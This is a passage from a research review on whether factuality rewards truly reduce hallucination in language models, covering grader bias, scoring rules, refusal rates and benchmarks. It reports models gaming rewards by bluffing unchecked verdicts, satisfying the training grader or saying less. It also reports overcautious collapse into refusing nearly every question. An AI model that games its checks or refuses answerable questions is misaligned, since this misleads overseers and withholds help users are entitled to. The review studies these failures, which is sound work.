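(0.249 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 14.0% after training

In this case, the reward reduced hallucinations by 23%, not the 10% implied by the published figures. False alarms made up nearly half of the flags before training, which hid much of the improvement.

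That calculation assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates for both models. The same observed fall could come from a change in the grader's errors alone:

| What changed | Recall | False-alarm rate | True hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hallucinates less | 81% → 81% | 15.8% → 15.8% | 18.2% → 14.0% |
| The grader misses more hallucinations | 81% → 66% | 15.8% → 15.8% | 18.2% → 18.2% |
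| The grader raises fewer false alarms | 81% → 81% | 15.8% → 12.5% | 18.2% → 18.2% |

The last row needs the smallest change because most entities are sound, and a slightly lower false-alarm rate affects all the sound ones. That rate could fall without the answers becoming more accurate if the trained model stated better-documented facts, which a web search confirms more easily.

The borrowed rates are only illustrative. Gemini probably raised fewer false alarms than Claude, because *Features as Rewards* used a narrower criterion for a hallucination. The equation also treats a missed hallucination as an entity labelled sound, but the errors Claude missed in the planted-error test never entered the list of entities, which would slightly change a rate calculated per entity.

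Godbole and Jia show that graders' error rates do differ between the models being graded. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overestimated by 7.3 percentage points how much small models could still improve, but by only 0.8 points for larger models. This 6.5-point gap is more than twice the 2.7-point fall in the example. However, when human labels showed a statistically clear difference between two models, no grader ranked them in the opposite order. The graders' usual mistakes were reporting a difference where there was none and missing a real one.

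The first row of the table seems the most plausible for *Features as Rewards*, because the models before and after training are much more alike than a small model and a large one. The reward also scored only repairs, so training didn't directly reward the model for plain answers that fool a grader.

Bias is a greater concern when the reward and the test use the same claim-checking method. The largest gain measured this way was in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where precision rose from 45% to 68%. The audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* suggests that VeriScore rejects about 40% of supported claims. If that rate applied here before training, it would have to fall to about 9% to produce the whole gain without any real improvement in precision, which is hard to believe. A fall to 25% would explain about half of the gain, and is more plausible if the model learned to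 prefer claims that a search snippet can confirm.

### An audit that could tell the difference

According to Godbole and Jia, anyone who says that one system hallucinates less than another should validate the grader on claims from both. For a factuality reward, this means taking random samples of answers from before and after training, mixing them, and hiding their source and the grader's labels from the annotators. The annotators should check the entities that the grader marked and also mark entities in the full text themselves, because Claude had never marked any of the errors it missed in the planted-error test. They also need a separate label for claims they can't settle. The researchers can then calculate the grader's recall and false-alarm rate for each model.

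A grader's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Godbole and Jia measured these rates on one model and used them to correct the grader's estimates for five others, in four datasets. The average error of the estimates fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points in one dataset but rose in the other three, in one of them from 15.4 to 26.9. The correction was especially poor when the rates came from the most accurate model, because its answers contained too few unsupported claims to measure how many the grader caught. An audit of a well-trained model would have the same problem unless the sample were large.

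By a standard sample-size calculation, the annotators would need about 140 real hallucinations from each model to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a recall of 81% from one of 66%. If 18% of entities are hallucinated, they would have to check about 750 entities per model to find that many. Detecting a fall in false alarms from 15.8% to 12.5% would require checking about 2,100 entities per model.

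It may be simpler to have people estimate both hallucination rates directly, without the grader. About 1,200 entities from each model would be enough to distinguish 18% from 14%, provided they came from many different answers, because errors in the same answer tend to be related. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, so 2,400 entities would cost around $18,000. Harder claims would cost more, and annotator mistakes would increase the number of entities needed. The *DeepFact* experiment suggests that annotators might make fewer mistakes if they first labeled everything independently, then reviewed the grader's evidence wherever it disagreed with them.

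The existing audits are too small or too incomplete for this purpose. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* audited only 50 claims per model, and *Features as Rewards* reported no agreement rates for its audit. Tian and colleagues came closer to the direct approach by having humans count errors, but they found accuracy differences of 18 to 27 points, which would take far fewer labels to confirm than the four-point difference in the example.

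## Do trained models make fewer errors, or say less?

A model's share of unsupported claims can fall for several reasons, so even perfect labels would not show whether it has become more truthful. Suppose a model's biography of Ilse Varga gives 1958 as the year the Lenta Bridge opened. After training, the model might give the correct year, 1964. It might also write "possibly 1958", leave the date out, or reply that it doesn't know who Varga was. All of these can lower the rate, but only the first means the model has become better at stating facts.

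A user might still want a model to hedge, leave out details or refuse. Hedging is useful if the model hedges mostly where it is wrong, because the reader then knows which details to check. It may not lower the measured error rate, since a grader that reduces "possibly 1958" to "the bridge opened in 1958" would still count an error if the date is wrong. When a model leaves out a date, the reader loses information only if the date was true. A refusal is better than an invented drug dose, but worse than a correct answer that the model could have given.

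### Scoring rules that favor guessing or refusing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing. If two models have the same knowledge, but one says "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser ranks higher because it loses no points for wrong answers. Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will therefore tend to choose guessers. A few specialized hallucination tests can't offset this if the main leaderboards still score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

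*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all the questions and gets more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

They propose subtracting L points for a wrong answer and stating the penalty in the prompt. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)L on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing pays only if

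*p* > L / (1 + L)

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

They tested the idea on four leading models by having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so it seemed to make the models worse. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for wrong answers, the same precaution improved every model's score. Without it, all four models were so overconfident that at penalties of 3 and 9 they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can determine whether a safer method looks better or worse. It doesn't test how much of today's hallucination comes from developers optimizing for accuracy scores, which would be much harder to establish.

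A reward can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as KnowRL's does with its +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model would be right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Refusing earns 1, so it pays more whenever *p* is below two-thirds. A model that is right 60% of the time would earn 0.8 per question by answering and 1 by refusing. KnowRL's bonus for supported reasoning lowers the threshold, but only to one-half even if every wrong answer earns the full bonus. This probably helps explain why four retrained KnowRL models ended up refusing almost everything. For any reward that pays *a* for a correct answer, *c* for a refusal and −*w* for a wrong answer, answering pays only if

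*p* > (*c* + *w*) / (*a* + *w*)

### Training can remove refusals or multiply them

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often models refuse after training with a reward that gives no credit for refusing. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. On one set of unanswerable maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models, which they call the hallucination tax.

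To remedy this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unsolvable, for example by deleting essential information, and rewarded refusals on those. The same Qwen model then refused 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable maths problems fell by between zero and seven percentage points. Larger shares of unsolvable problems lowered accuracy more. When half of the training problems were unsolvable, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on solvable ones dropped from about 36% to 25%.

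All the solvable test questions were maths, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have reached the same 99%.

*TruthRL* offers a better test because it counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same factual questions. Its reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. GRPO compares the reward for each response with the average for a group of responses sampled for the same question. Abstentions therefore become more likely when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, and less likely when the reverse is true.

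When Llama-3.1-8B could read retrieved documents, training reduced its wrong answers on CRAG, the question set that also supplied the training data, from 43.5% to 19.4%. Its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so it became more accurate as well as more cautious. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, and abstentions tripled from 15% to 45%. In this setting, which is closer to writing a biography from memory, the model improved only by declining to answer more often.

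Most of those abstentions seem to have been appropriate, since the model lost so few correct answers. When given documents, the model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. A version trained with a two-way reward, which treats abstentions as errors, got nearly all of those questions wrong. Training can cause a greater loss of correct answers on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen2.5-7B working without documents abstained 91% of the time after training, and its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

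Changing the reward for abstention shows the trade-off directly. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even *p* | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions and loses about one correct answer. Moving from the second to the third avoids another 3.6 wrong answers but loses six correct ones. The developers prefer the second row, but their main score, correct minus wrong, favors it because both the score and that row's reward give abstentions zero credit. If each abstention were worth half a point, the third row would score 51.6 and the second 49.2. The choice between the rows depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given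 use.

These break-even points assume that *p* stays fixed, but training can change it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that pay *b* for a reply nobody can check and *r* for one that passes a check. An attempt that passes with probability *p* is worth *pr*, so training should favor attempts when

*pr* / *b* > 1

In their programming task, the model either calls a function correct, which earns *b* without any proof, or calls it buggy and supplies an input that makes it fail. A bluff, calling a buggy function correct, therefore always earns *b*. In their maths task, "I don't know" is the reply that earns a reward without a check. The small model they trained got 70% of the problems right when it answered, so rewarding refusals with more than 0.7 of a correct answer's reward should push it toward refusing everything. The same rule applies to KnowRL. Adding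 one point to every outcome makes its rewards 3, 2 and 0 without affecting training, because GRPO only compares rewards within a group. The ratio then passes 1 at the same two-thirds.

Across logic puzzles, code and maths, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Runs that started slightly below 1 could collapse or recover, because the model gets better at attempts while the unchecked reply is replacing them. In one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, four runs bluffed more at first and then recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, so getting better at them did not increase the reward. All four collapsed. Recovery is probably harder for questions of fact, because practice can improve a model's proofs more easily than its recall of a forgotten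 birthday.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a logic model that had collapsed into bluffing, a probe fitted before training could still read the right verdict from the activations. How often a model bluffs or refuses is therefore a poor guide to what information its activations contain.

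### Dropping claims from a long answer

In a long answer, a model can leave out individual claims without refusing the whole question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models on questions needing short answers and questions needing long ones. A short answer earned 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and a refusal earned 0.1. A long answer earned 1 if the grader found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 if it was uninformative and another 0.2 for faulty formatting.

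The long-answer reward strongly favors brevity. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of containing no errors, and one with twenty claims has a 36% chance. Even after the full deduction for being uninformative, the short answer would receive an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of claims and the average number of claims per answer. Multiplying the two gives the number of supported claims, which shows what the models gave up:

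| Model and test | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| MiMo-7B, questions about a supplied document | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

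The first row shows a clear improvement. Qwen3-4B made more supported claims and eliminated most of the unsupported ones, even though it refused about 30% of the biography requests. On LongFact, it made six fewer supported claims per answer and two fewer unsupported ones. That could be a good tradeoff if the six supported claims were trivial, but the counts don't show whether they were.

The study's other main measure, the share of answers without any error, does not show this difference because it counts a refusal that contains no claims as correct. Qwen3-4B's score on biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals could account for up to 30 of those 44 points.

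Models also learn to refuse more quickly than they learn to answer correctly. On short trivia questions, MiMo's error rate dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose noticeably only later. Refusal can also depend on an explicit instruction. In a side experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped refusing unanswerable questions altogether.

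Two rewards were meant to keep answers informative. A reward for making more claims lengthened answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the options compared. A reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's didn't add many claims, perhaps because the judge penalized errors in the original model's longer answers.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, several of the same researchers instead specify what each answer should contain. Two models independently draft a rubric, a list of required and optional points for one question, and a third merges the drafts. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and optional points count only once it has covered all the required ones. The researchers then compared five rewards. "Support" in the table means a point for an answer with no unsupported sentence. "Detail" and "relevance" are adapted from the terms in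 *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The results are averages over four factual tests for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | .459 | 16.0 |
| Support | 41.2% | .334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | .418 | 19.9 |
| Support and rubric | 25.8% | .480 | 23.0 |
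| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3% | .499 | 24.9 |
| Rubric | 9.7% | .546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of faultless answers, but coverage fell by more than a quarter. The effects were larger in a second model, a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its share of faultless answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while coverage fell from .364 to .163 and the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs, its answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

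Much of this gain could come from length alone. If errors were independent, cutting Qwen's answers from 16 sentences to 11.7 would raise the share of error-free answers from 21% to 32%, even if no sentence became more accurate. That is about half of the observed rise. For the Llama model, the same calculation predicts a share of 50%, which would account for almost the whole rise. These estimates are rough because they use averages over four tests and because real errors tend to cluster, which makes length matter less.

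The reward that combined support, rubric and relevance did better, raising the share of faultless answers and rubric coverage in both models. It also improved their creative writing, which support alone had made worse. For the Llama model, 38.2% of answers were faultless and coverage rose to .461, with only slightly fewer sentences than before training, so shorter answers can't explain much of the gain. However, the test used the same kind of rubric as the reward, so the coverage scores partly measure how well the models learned to satisfy such rubrics.

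### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Counting supported claims, as F1@K does, can't distinguish the main fact about a person from a minor one. *Beyond Precision* builds a list of reference facts from retrieved documents and has a model rate each one from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, in the simplest case by adding them, into an importance score. Then

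weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all reference facts

Suppose a user asks who Ilse Varga was, and the documents contain four facts whose importance weights total 5: she designed the Lenta Bridge (2), it opened in 1964 (1.5), she grew up in Szeged (1), and she taught evening classes (0.5). An answer that mentions only Szeged and the evening classes has perfect precision and covers half of the facts, but its weighted recall is 1.5/5, or 30%, because it leaves out the bridge.

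The developers used this approach with equal weights to test six models on three sets of prompts. For biographies, precision ranged from 6% to 14% and recall from 3% to 11%. These figures are very low partly because a claim counted as supported only if the few retrieved documents confirmed it. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, although the developers conclude that models are better at precision than at recall. The most verbose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the highest recall and the lowest precision on LongFact.

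Weighted recall has no penalty for errors. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) combines it with one in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs that also has a text-only version. Its rubrics can express more than a list of required facts. For a question about a dish, a rubric might require all of the core ingredients, any two of several common variations, and the cooking steps in the right order. Fixed rules turn each rubric into about 15 simple checks in three tiers: answer-critical, valuable and context.

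A judge decides whether the answer meets each check (M), partially meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a tier is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

and the three tiers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For Varga, the design of the bridge could be answer-critical, its opening date and her hometown valuable, and the evening classes context. Three short answers would then score as follows:

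| Answer | Precision | Weighted recall | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She grew up in Szeged and taught evening classes | 100% | 30% | .25 |
| She designed the Lenta Bridge, which opened in 1958 | 50% | 40% | .40 |
| She designed the Lenta Bridge | 100% | 40% | .60 |

Precision doesn't distinguish the first answer from the third, and weighted recall doesn't distinguish the second from the third, but the GAMUT score ranks all three sensibly.

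Among the 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested on the photographs, omissions were far more common than contradictions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%, missing 29% of the checks and contradicting 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer, 2.6%, but scored 53.1% because it missed 39%. However, false statements about anything outside the rubric don't lower the score, so an answer could invent a second career for Varga without losing a point. A study of factuality rewards therefore needs claim-by-claim checking as well as GAMUT.

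### Figures to report together

A study that reports a lower hallucination rate should also give the number of supported and unsupported claims per prompt, before and after training, counting a refusal as zero of each. Averaging over only the answered prompts would hide refusals. The study should report separate refusal rates for questions the original model could usually answer and those it couldn't, because only refusals of the second kind are clearly useful. Weighted recall or a rubric score on the same prompts would show whether the lost claims mattered. The study should also count hedged claims separately and report their error rate, since an answer that hedges every claim is uninformative.

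Two further comparisons would help separate knowledge from caution. Researchers could have the original model drop its least confident claims until its answers are as short as the trained model's. If the trained model still makes fewer errors, training did more than shorten the answers. Researchers could also tell both models to guess when unsure. The short-question test in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* took this approach, and its results suggest that the binary reward made the model more cautious without much changing its knowledge.

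## Do the gains hold on tests built independently of the reward?

Even a study that counts omissions and refusals needs a grader to find the errors. In most studies of factuality rewards, that grader resembles the one that supplied the reward, and the evidence often overlaps too. The table shows how far seven reward methods for long answers separated testing from training:

| Different from training? | Prompts | Subject area | Grader | Evidence source |
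|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | Yes | No | Yes, human raters as well as FActScore | No, Wikipedia |
| FLAME | Yes | Partly, from general requests to biographies | Partly, two similar pipelines | No, Wikipedia |
| FactAlign | Yes | Yes, in one experiment | Partly, GPT-3.5 had a role in both | No, Wikipedia (but the web in a later retest) |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Yes | Partly, a broad mix in both | Partly, VeriScore's steps with other models | No, Google Search |
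| Binary reward | Yes | Partly, a broad mix in training | Yes, another model and another method | Unclear |
| KLCF | Yes | Partly, a broad mix in testing | No, one model labelled training claims and scored the tests | No for biographies, Wikipedia |
| *Features as Rewards* | Yes | No | No, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, web search |

All seven used new prompts, which rules out memorized answers but little else. A model trained on biographies might learn to leave out birth dates because it often gets them wrong. That habit would help with new biographies but not with an account of a court case, so only a test in a new subject area would reveal it. Only FactAlign held out topics on purpose, and even there, general preference data alone produced more than half of the gain.

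FactTune's human raters are the best check in the table for ruling out tricks that fool only one grader. The next best is the test of the binary reward, which uses a different model and method from the reward itself.

The choice of evidence alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 14, other websites support another 21, and nothing supports 65. (These are roughly the rates for the untrained model's biographies in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*) If training only teaches the model to replace those 21 claims with facts from Wikipedia, its precision rises from 14% to 35% when measured against Wikipedia but stays at 35% when measured against the web. A gain on both measures would mean that the model makes fewer unsupported claims. The released FactAlign model passes this test because its small gain in the independent retest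 was about the same with either source.

None of the seven studies clearly changed all four things at once. Their separate safeguards don't combine into one good test, because each applied to a different model and reward.

### Citations in a conversation

Tests that other people built for general use avoid most of this overlap. The most relevant one for long answers is *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another model asks a follow-up question, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

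For the first three subjects, a grader checks up to five claims from each answer. It runs up to five rounds of searches, opens web pages and PDFs, and stops when it has enough evidence. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Suppose a biography of Ilse Varga correctly states that the Lenta Bridge opened in 1964, but cites a county report that never mentions the opening. HalluHard would count the claim as hallucinated, but VeriScore would count it as supported if its search results confirmed the date.

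Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for invented packages, imports and functions, and fails the whole answer if it finds one. The overall rate averages the four subjects, so it mixes the share of claims in the other three with the share of answers in programming.

Reading whole documents seems to make the grader somewhat more accurate. Two postgraduate students labelled the claims in ten answers to research questions. HalluHard's grader, which reads whole documents, matched their agreed labels on whether the source supported each claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which sees only search snippets. The difference is seven or eight claims out of just over 120.

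In HalluHard's three subjects with citations, hallucination rates tend to rise in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeat their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. The rewards in the table score each answer separately, so they don't directly train a model to correct a bad citation from an earlier turn.

HalluHard samples a fixed number of claims from each answer, so a long answer doesn't count more than a short one. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes models with short and long answers comparable, but a model can still get a lower hallucination rate by saying less. Suppose one model makes five easy claims, all correct, and another makes the same five plus fifteen harder ones, six of them wrong. If five claims are sampled at random from each answer, the first model's rate is zero and the second's is 30% on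 average. Like the reward studies, HalluHard therefore also needs a measure of completeness.

### Short questions and different denominators

Most other independent tests ask short questions. AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a version from October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

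hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it can rise when a model makes fewer errors. Here is an invented model on 100 questions, before and after it learns more facts:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not correct |
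|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| After | 80 | 8 | 12 | 8% | 9% | 40% |

The effect is large for real models too. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly (its hallucination rate). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so by the same calculation it answered about 59% correctly and under 5% wrongly. Gemini has the higher net score because it declines far more of the questions it can't answer.

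*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) handles refusals differently. Its main score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. The test has 1,000 questions, cut from the 4,326 in OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing duplicates and correcting or dropping faulty answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both got about 54% of their attempts right, so their hallucination rates per attempt were about equal. But GPT-5 attempted nearly everything and answered 44% of all questions wrongly, while Opus 4 declined 64.5% and answered only 16% wrongly.

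The wording of the prompt can remove the difference. The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions, and since August 27, 2026 its prompt has told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions. Epoch AI's scores therefore measure what a model can recall and barely measure whether it admits ignorance. This makes them useful for checking whether a reward has added knowledge or only made the model more cautious.

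*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google test suite that reports a model's average accuracy, not a hallucination rate, on four tests: questions about images, short questions from memory, short questions with web search, and long answers based on a supplied document. Only the last is built around long text, and it measures faithfulness to the document, which is a different skill from writing an accurate biography from memory. At the launch in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8, up from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The whole improvement came from the short questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor on document-based answers, at 69.0 against 74.2.

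Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses people instead of an automatic grader to assess chatbot answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its benchmark, the team asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They found that many answers were reliable, but that some presented old information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A claim-by-claim grader could easily miss the second kind of mistake, because a web search would support the rule. The report's overview gives no single hallucination rate, and 22 questions are too few to estimate one for long answers in general.

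| Test | What it counts | Divided by | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Claims whose source is missing or doesn't support them | Claims checked, or whole answers for programming | 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5 with search, February 2026) |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Wrong short answers | All responses that were not correct | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026) |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct short answers | All questions and attempted questions, combined | 55.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, September 2025) |
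| FACTS | Accurate answers | All questions, averaged over four tests | 68.8 (Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025) |
| Full Fact | Problems on five criteria | No single rate | – |

HalluHard and AA-Omniscience ask different questions, count different things as errors and use different denominators, and HalluHard's best configuration could also search the web. Their results of 30% and 4% therefore don't show that one model hallucinates seven times as much as another.

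A test built independently of the reward stops being independent if developers train on its questions. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so developers could train on them from now on. Epoch AI suspects that this has already happened with SimpleQA Verified and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. FACTS and Artificial Analysis both keep some of their questions private. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones.

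A harder problem for reward research is that these tests are designed for the strongest models. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, hallucinated in 97% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. The 8-billion-parameter models in most reward studies would probably do no better, and a test that nearly every claim fails can't detect a modest improvement.

### Rates reported for deployed models

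OpenAI has published hallucination rates for long answers to prompts from LongFact and FActScore. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of GPT-5 and earlier models, the rates range from 0.8% to 37.7%, depending on the model and the prompts. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, they range from 0.6% to 5.7%. Browsing probably explains much of that difference, but the second chart also omits two of the first chart's seven models.

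HalluHard allows cleaner comparisons, because it applies the same questions and grader to models that differ in known ways:

| Change | HalluHard rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 gets web search | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning gets web search | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Larger model (GPT-5-nano to GPT-5) | 85.1% → 71.8% |
| Newer model (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) | 71.8% → 58.8% |
| GPT-5 reasons before answering | 71.8% → 64.8% |

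Each of these changes moves the rate by 7 to 30 points. A new product often combines several of them, so the overall change would not reveal whether a reward lowered the rate by five points or had no effect.

Announced hallucination rates can be weak evidence of improvement, as the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's announcement first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The figure changed to 2% within hours and was back to 4.2% by the next day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra hallucinated 66% less than Sol according to the first pair of figures and 79% less according to the second, though neither model had changed.

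OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test setup. Noise of that size could be as large as a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that Astra's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) doesn't give the number of test items. Sampling alone would give a rate of 4.2% a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 independent items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

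The comparison between Sol and Astra does not isolate a cause either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Google's FACTS scores have the same limitation, since Gemini 3 Pro differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro in much more than one reward. The outside comparisons of Anthropic's Claude models have it too, since those models differ in size and age. A falling hallucination rate in deployed models is therefore evidence about factuality rewards only if the developer also tests an otherwise identical model trained without the reward.

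### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would compare two sets of training runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts, number of steps and penalty for drift. One set would reward factuality and relevance, and the other relevance alone. Comparing the trained model only with the starting model isn't enough, because any further training can change how long, cautious or detailed the answers are. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, rewarding overall quality alone made hallucinations more common.

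Several runs are necessary because results vary by chance from run to run. Suppose repeated runs of the same method give hallucination rates with a standard deviation of two points. With three runs in each set, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about six points. With five, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about four points.

The test should change all four things in the first table. If training used biographies and medical questions, the test could use law and the history of engineering, with questions that the starting model answers partly right, leaving room to improve. If the reward came from VeriScore and Google snippets, the test could use a grader that reads full documents, as HalluHard's does, and takes its evidence from court records or library archives. The test should also include some follow-up questions, since errors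 can carry over from one turn to the next.

People would then search for evidence on about 1,200 entities from each set, drawn from many answers, without knowing which reward produced them.

Testing every model with and without web search would add little to the cost. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, so a reward that helps a model write from memory might make much less difference once the model can look things up. The result with search may matter more to most users of current products.

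This design needs six to ten training runs, each as large as the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the team that tried to reproduce the published methods managed only about a tenth of one such run.

The pattern of results would show what the reward had taught the model:

- If the factuality runs do better only with the training grader, they have learned to satisfy that grader.
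- If they do better with every grader, but only on biographies and medicine, they have learned something about those subjects that doesn't carry over.
- If unsupported claims fall on the new subjects and supported ones fall just as fast, the models mostly say less.
- If human annotators find fewer false claims on the new subjects and at least as many true and relevant ones, the reward has made long answers more factual.
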